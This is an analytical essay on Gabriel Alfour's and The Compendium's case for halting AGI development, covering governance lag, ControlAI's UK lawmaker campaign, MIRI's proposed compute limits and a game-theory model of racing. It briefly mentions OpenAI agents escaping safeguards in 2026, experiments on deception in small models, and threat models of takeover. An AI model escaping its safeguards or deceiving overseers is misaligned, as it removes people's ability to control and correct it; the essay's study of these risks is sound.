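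The Compendium also accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself by releasing Claude after writing that it did not want to advance the rate of AI progress. The reader supplied the rest of Anthropic's passage, which says that the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. This context weakens the charge of hypocrisy but supports the Compendium's account of the race, because Anthropic held back only until its competitors had come closer.

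In 2022, Alfour agreed that he had to show why AI would speed up the danger more than the remedy, but he left the question open. *The Compendium* contains a possible answer. He and his co-authors argued that people must check alignment research even when AI produces it, so the work "runs into a bottleneck of human comprehension and supervision". They compared the reviewers to preschoolers assessing a million Einsteins, and thought that checking any single breakthrough would take years. Developers who want a more capable model have an easier job because they can run it and see what it does.

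One reader expected a much smaller gap between AI and its reviewers, like that between smart scientists and the somewhat smarter ones whose work they review. The smarter scientists would have to reveal their unfinished reasoning and undergo tests in extreme situations. This would work best if AI improved gradually. After the kind of jump The Compendium warns of, the reviewers could be too far behind for their review to help.

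Experiments from 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic's agents made progress on deception in small models because they could measure it, which is the kind of automated safety work Christiano had hoped for. The *TASTE* results suggest that people still have to choose between safety ideas when no such measurement exists. Christiano could reply that AI will get better at choosing too, but the newer models' scores are weak evidence that this judgement does not improve automatically as models get better at other work.

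## Why Alfour wants AGI development halted now

Alfour's case for a halt starts with his view that technology has outgrown the governments and institutions that manage it. He thinks AI will make this much worse by accelerating every technology at once. In his July 2025 interview with Clearer Thinking, he imagined a world with institutions so good that people would be delighted to discover a way to build nuclear weapons for under a thousand dollars, because they could use them to reshape land or change the weather without worrying about an attack. In the actual world, he said, the same discovery would frighten everyone.

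Alfour sees any regulation as a first guess that lawmakers should test, correct and replace, which now takes them years or election cycles. Suppose, in an example that is not his, that a government revises its rules every four years. A capability that doubles every year grows 16-fold between revisions, and one that doubles every four months grows 4,096-fold. If growth becomes "more than just exponential", as he expects once AI automates research, the doubling time will keep shrinking and even yearly revisions would eventually be too slow. Some rules stay useful for longer, such as a duty to prove a system safe before selling it, which applies however capable the system is, though somebody still has to know how to test it.

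### Why he expects no obvious moment to stop

The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that AI companies already work by trial and error. Alfour agreed that this could be a safe way to build more powerful AI, but he said the companies were "killing this iteration process" by trying to automate research and reach superintelligence as fast as possible. He compared them to someone who admits that nobody can write a reliable constitution and then plans to impose one on the whole world by force. He also thought AI development would become harder to control as humans did less of the research, because regulators would no longer be regulating humans.

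Even with automation, a company could still proceed by trial and error, testing each model before letting it build the next. Alfour's argument therefore also requires that competition keeps companies from waiting for the results, which is plausible in a race, and that some mistakes cannot be undone. Whether they can be undone depends on how powerful the systems become between tests. Christiano's 2022 reply also applies here, because AI could speed up the discovery of mistakes too.

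Before research is automated, Alfour sees the opposite problem. He accused OpenAI's Sam Altman of "frog boiling", releasing so many intermediate models that the public and regulators get used to each small step. This leaves no Schelling point, an obvious moment for people to act together without arranging it beforehand. He expected people to blame failures on a foolish user, bad luck or whoever built the app, and said AI companies were already paying for lobbying and publicity to encourage this.

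OpenAI's pauses in 2026 count somewhat against Alfour's argument, because the company treated its agents' escapes as failures of its own safeguards and stopped some training. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume. Alfour's best reason for not waiting is that, if he is right about both periods, governments will see too little to alarm them before research is automated and have too little time to react afterward.

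### What he asks for

In their summary of *The Compendium*, Leahy and colleagues wrote that humanity must oppose the race to AGI and build global governance "mature enough to develop technology conscientiously and justly". They thought this was possible but far off. Their advice to readers focused on civic action and communication. One reader found it odd to call AI the most important issue in the world and then recommend posting on Twitter and talking to friends. The reply was that the authors had cut a section on how such efforts would add up to preventing extinction, because they could not explain it clearly in time for the first version.

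In the interview, Alfour described an international agreement under which AI would grow "very incrementally". Developers could not let agents work over longer periods until they had proved them safe at smaller scales and in many contexts. He compared this to the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. So the agreement would let AI progress continue, but would forbid the route he thinks companies are taking.

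The campaign he says he originated, the Direct Institutional Plan, has two steps. Supporters first design policies against ASI and the technologies leading to it. They then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask them to take a public position. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists the policies:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
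- a ban on dangerous abilities and precursors, including automated AI research and hacking
- a requirement that companies show an AI will not use forbidden abilities before they run it
- licences for advanced AI development

Countries would adopt these measures at home and then build pressure for a treaty. The list does not mention AGI, but AGI as *The Compendium* defines it could do AI research. A ban on automated AI research would therefore stop companies from building AGI, or at least from using it for AI research, which is what they most want it for.

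The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that also favours a halt, has worked out in more detail what a halt would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could produce more capable models without larger training runs.

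The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, had used about four times that much computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their agreement would give up useful AI abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

### Whether lawmakers have heard of the risk

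Alfour thinks political will is missing mainly because nobody has told politicians about the danger. Alfour (2026) wrote in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers and members of the public had not heard of AGI, ASI or the risk of extinction. He complained that AI policy organisations act as if the problem were persuasion, so they worry about respectability and keep to milder subjects. Before his campaign began, many experts had warned that it was impossible to talk to politicians about extinction or binding regulation. In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign.

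By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign, while others signed without a meeting. Both writers declared a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

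These results are good evidence that the experts' warning was wrong, but weaker evidence that ignorance was the main obstacle, because lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more receptive than those who decline. In their statement, the signatories said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asked the UK to introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. They did not endorse a halt, and a lawmaker could sign the statement while wanting nothing stricter than mandatory safety tests.

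In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment that comes closer to what Alfour wants. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. ControlAI helped draft it, and the House of Commons had not yet considered it when lgonza wrote.

On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Alfour fears the same thing, but Burnham's remedy is much milder than the halt Alfour wants. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent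 checks and beneficial use. A company could meet all of these conditions and keep working toward superintelligence.

### If AGI is decades away

The most direct reason to stop now is *The Compendium*'s claim that AGI is close. If AGI were thirty years away, most of that urgency would disappear, though Alfour has an argument that some would remain. In replies to readers of his post *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, he wrote that political will can run out for good. He thought it had once been conceivable that a single G20 country would make banning ASI its priority, but that it no longer was. He feared that governments would become so captive that they had no independent will to govern.

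Kokotajlo had made a similar point about deadlines in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which may be years before an AI is powerful enough to take over. But Alfour gave little evidence that political will is disappearing permanently, and the growing support for his campaign suggests that some can be created. His remark is also somewhat at odds with ControlAI's plan, which needs individual countries to go first.

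His expectation of a sudden takeoff does not depend on when AGI arrives. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long AI will take to go from handling 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 25% chance of less than one year, 50% of less than four and 75% of less than ten. On these odds, the whole transition has an even chance of fitting between two revisions of the rules in the illustration above. A government that accepts them needs laws and inspectors in place before the transition starts, whether that is in 2028 or 2048, but if it knew the date was 2048, it would not have to stop anything in 2026.

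Governments don't know the date, and Alfour thinks tests will mislead them about it. He believes there is an "AI overhang", meaning that existing models can do more than anyone has yet got them to do. In his forum comments, he pointed to code agents, which he said do much better at programming mainly because of the software built around the model. He expected that in three years people would know much better what to do with the models they already had. Evaluators who miss these hidden abilities will think a system is safer than it is. An overhang also means that a ban on training larger models would not freeze AI's abilities, so if a government waited for clear danger before stopping, the danger could keep growing afterwards.

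Alfour also wants a halt because of the state of alignment research, a reason that would hold even if AGI were far off. In the interview he called the field "pre-paradigmatic", because researchers have no agreed vocabulary and no objective way to compare methods or measure progress. Developers find a visible failure, write a test for it and train the model until it passes. He argued that once they run out of tests to write, they can no longer tell whether the model is aligned. A child could write tests too, but a model that passed them would not be aligned with adults. He saw no theory that would let researchers predict how an agent would act over years from how it acted over an hour.

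If this is right, nobody should build superintelligence before alignment becomes a science, in this decade or any other. But if AGI is far enough away, the science might mature in time without a halt. Alfour thinks a science of alignment requires a scientific way to discover human values, a way to reconcile them across the world's population, and large advances in prediction and decision theory. A halt that lasted until all of this was finished could last for generations. It might end much sooner if the only requirement were an AI that reliably accepts correction and shutdown.

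The halt is urgent today mostly because timelines are short. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause is a strong enough policy that most forecast updates should not affect it. That is reasonable when a forecast moves by a year or two, but a move from five years to thirty is different, because a halt would then give up decades of benefits to prevent something that was not about to happen.

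### If rivals race on

Many critics think a halt is unrealistic because any country that stops will lose to one that continues. Scher and colleagues agree when a country acts alone. They estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

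*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine whether stopping together could serve both countries' interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1.

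If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − s) − 1

where P is its chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and B represents the speed gained by racing. Take two evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, so that P is 0.5 and W is 1, and let B be 1.5, as in one of the paper's scenarios. The threshold is then about 1.6. A companion formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if its rival keeps racing, which in this case is about 8.9.

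Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if it can trust the other to do the same, so a way to verify compliance could decide the outcome. Above 8.9, both pause even without trust. When one state has a large lead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

Anyone who expects lost control to mean extinction, as Alfour does, would probably put C far above 8.9, so they would consider racing a mistake even against a rival who won't stop. But political leaders make the decision, and they may think the danger is much smaller. If they put the risk from racing at 1% instead of 15% and expected the same gain in speed, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38. (The model does not allow this combination, because s sets both the risk and the speed.) The objection about rivals is therefore strongest when leaders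 doubt the danger, and Alfour's campaign to inform them at least addresses the right problem.

Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes, but they still see limited room for a moratorium at present. Their model also makes stopping look easier in some respects than it would be. It assumes that a pause removes all risk of catastrophe and that each state chooses only once, whereas a real halt would have to last for years while states were tempted to break it. They expect adding more countries would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain.

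### The cost of a wrong forecast

A government that halts AI development because it expects AGI soon may be wrong. It would then have given up medical and economic progress and built an intrusive inspection system to stop something still far away. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

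Alfour gave governments similar advice in the interview. He said those that cannot settle the debate themselves should hold what he called a portfolio of beliefs, giving some probability to AI going well, some to one team coming to dominate, and some to human extinction. They could then look for one plan that works in all three cases or prepare separate plans with "specific trigger points". He thought governments were instead waiting for a consensus that would never come. He also thought that even an age of abundance would go badly if they had not prepared for it.

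This is good advice, but it is not an argument for halting now. A government that sets a trigger lets development continue until the trigger is met. It might decide, for example, to suspend large training runs once an AI can do a company's research for a month without human help. Alfour named no triggers of his own, and *The Compendium*, which he co-wrote, criticises the plan of waiting for AI to cross a dangerous threshold. It argues that people dispute a threshold most when AI reaches it, and then redefine "real AI" as something further off. To avoid this problem, a trigger would have to be precise, and the law would have to specify in advance what happens when it is met.

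The government would also need the means to act. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends building an "off switch", infrastructure to monitor AI development and stop it if necessary, before countries agree they need to use it. Building it could take years, and MIRI thinks the switch should appeal to people who worry more about terrorism than extinction. If AGI turned out to be distant, the world would have paid for monitoring without giving up the technology.

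A deliberate slowdown would do less harm than a halt if the forecast is wrong. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. This would address much of Alfour's complaint about institutions. In the earlier illustration, slowing the doubling time from four months to a year cuts the growth between revisions from 4,096-fold to 16-fold. It would not satisfy his demand that alignment become a science first, because the research might not be finished by 2040.
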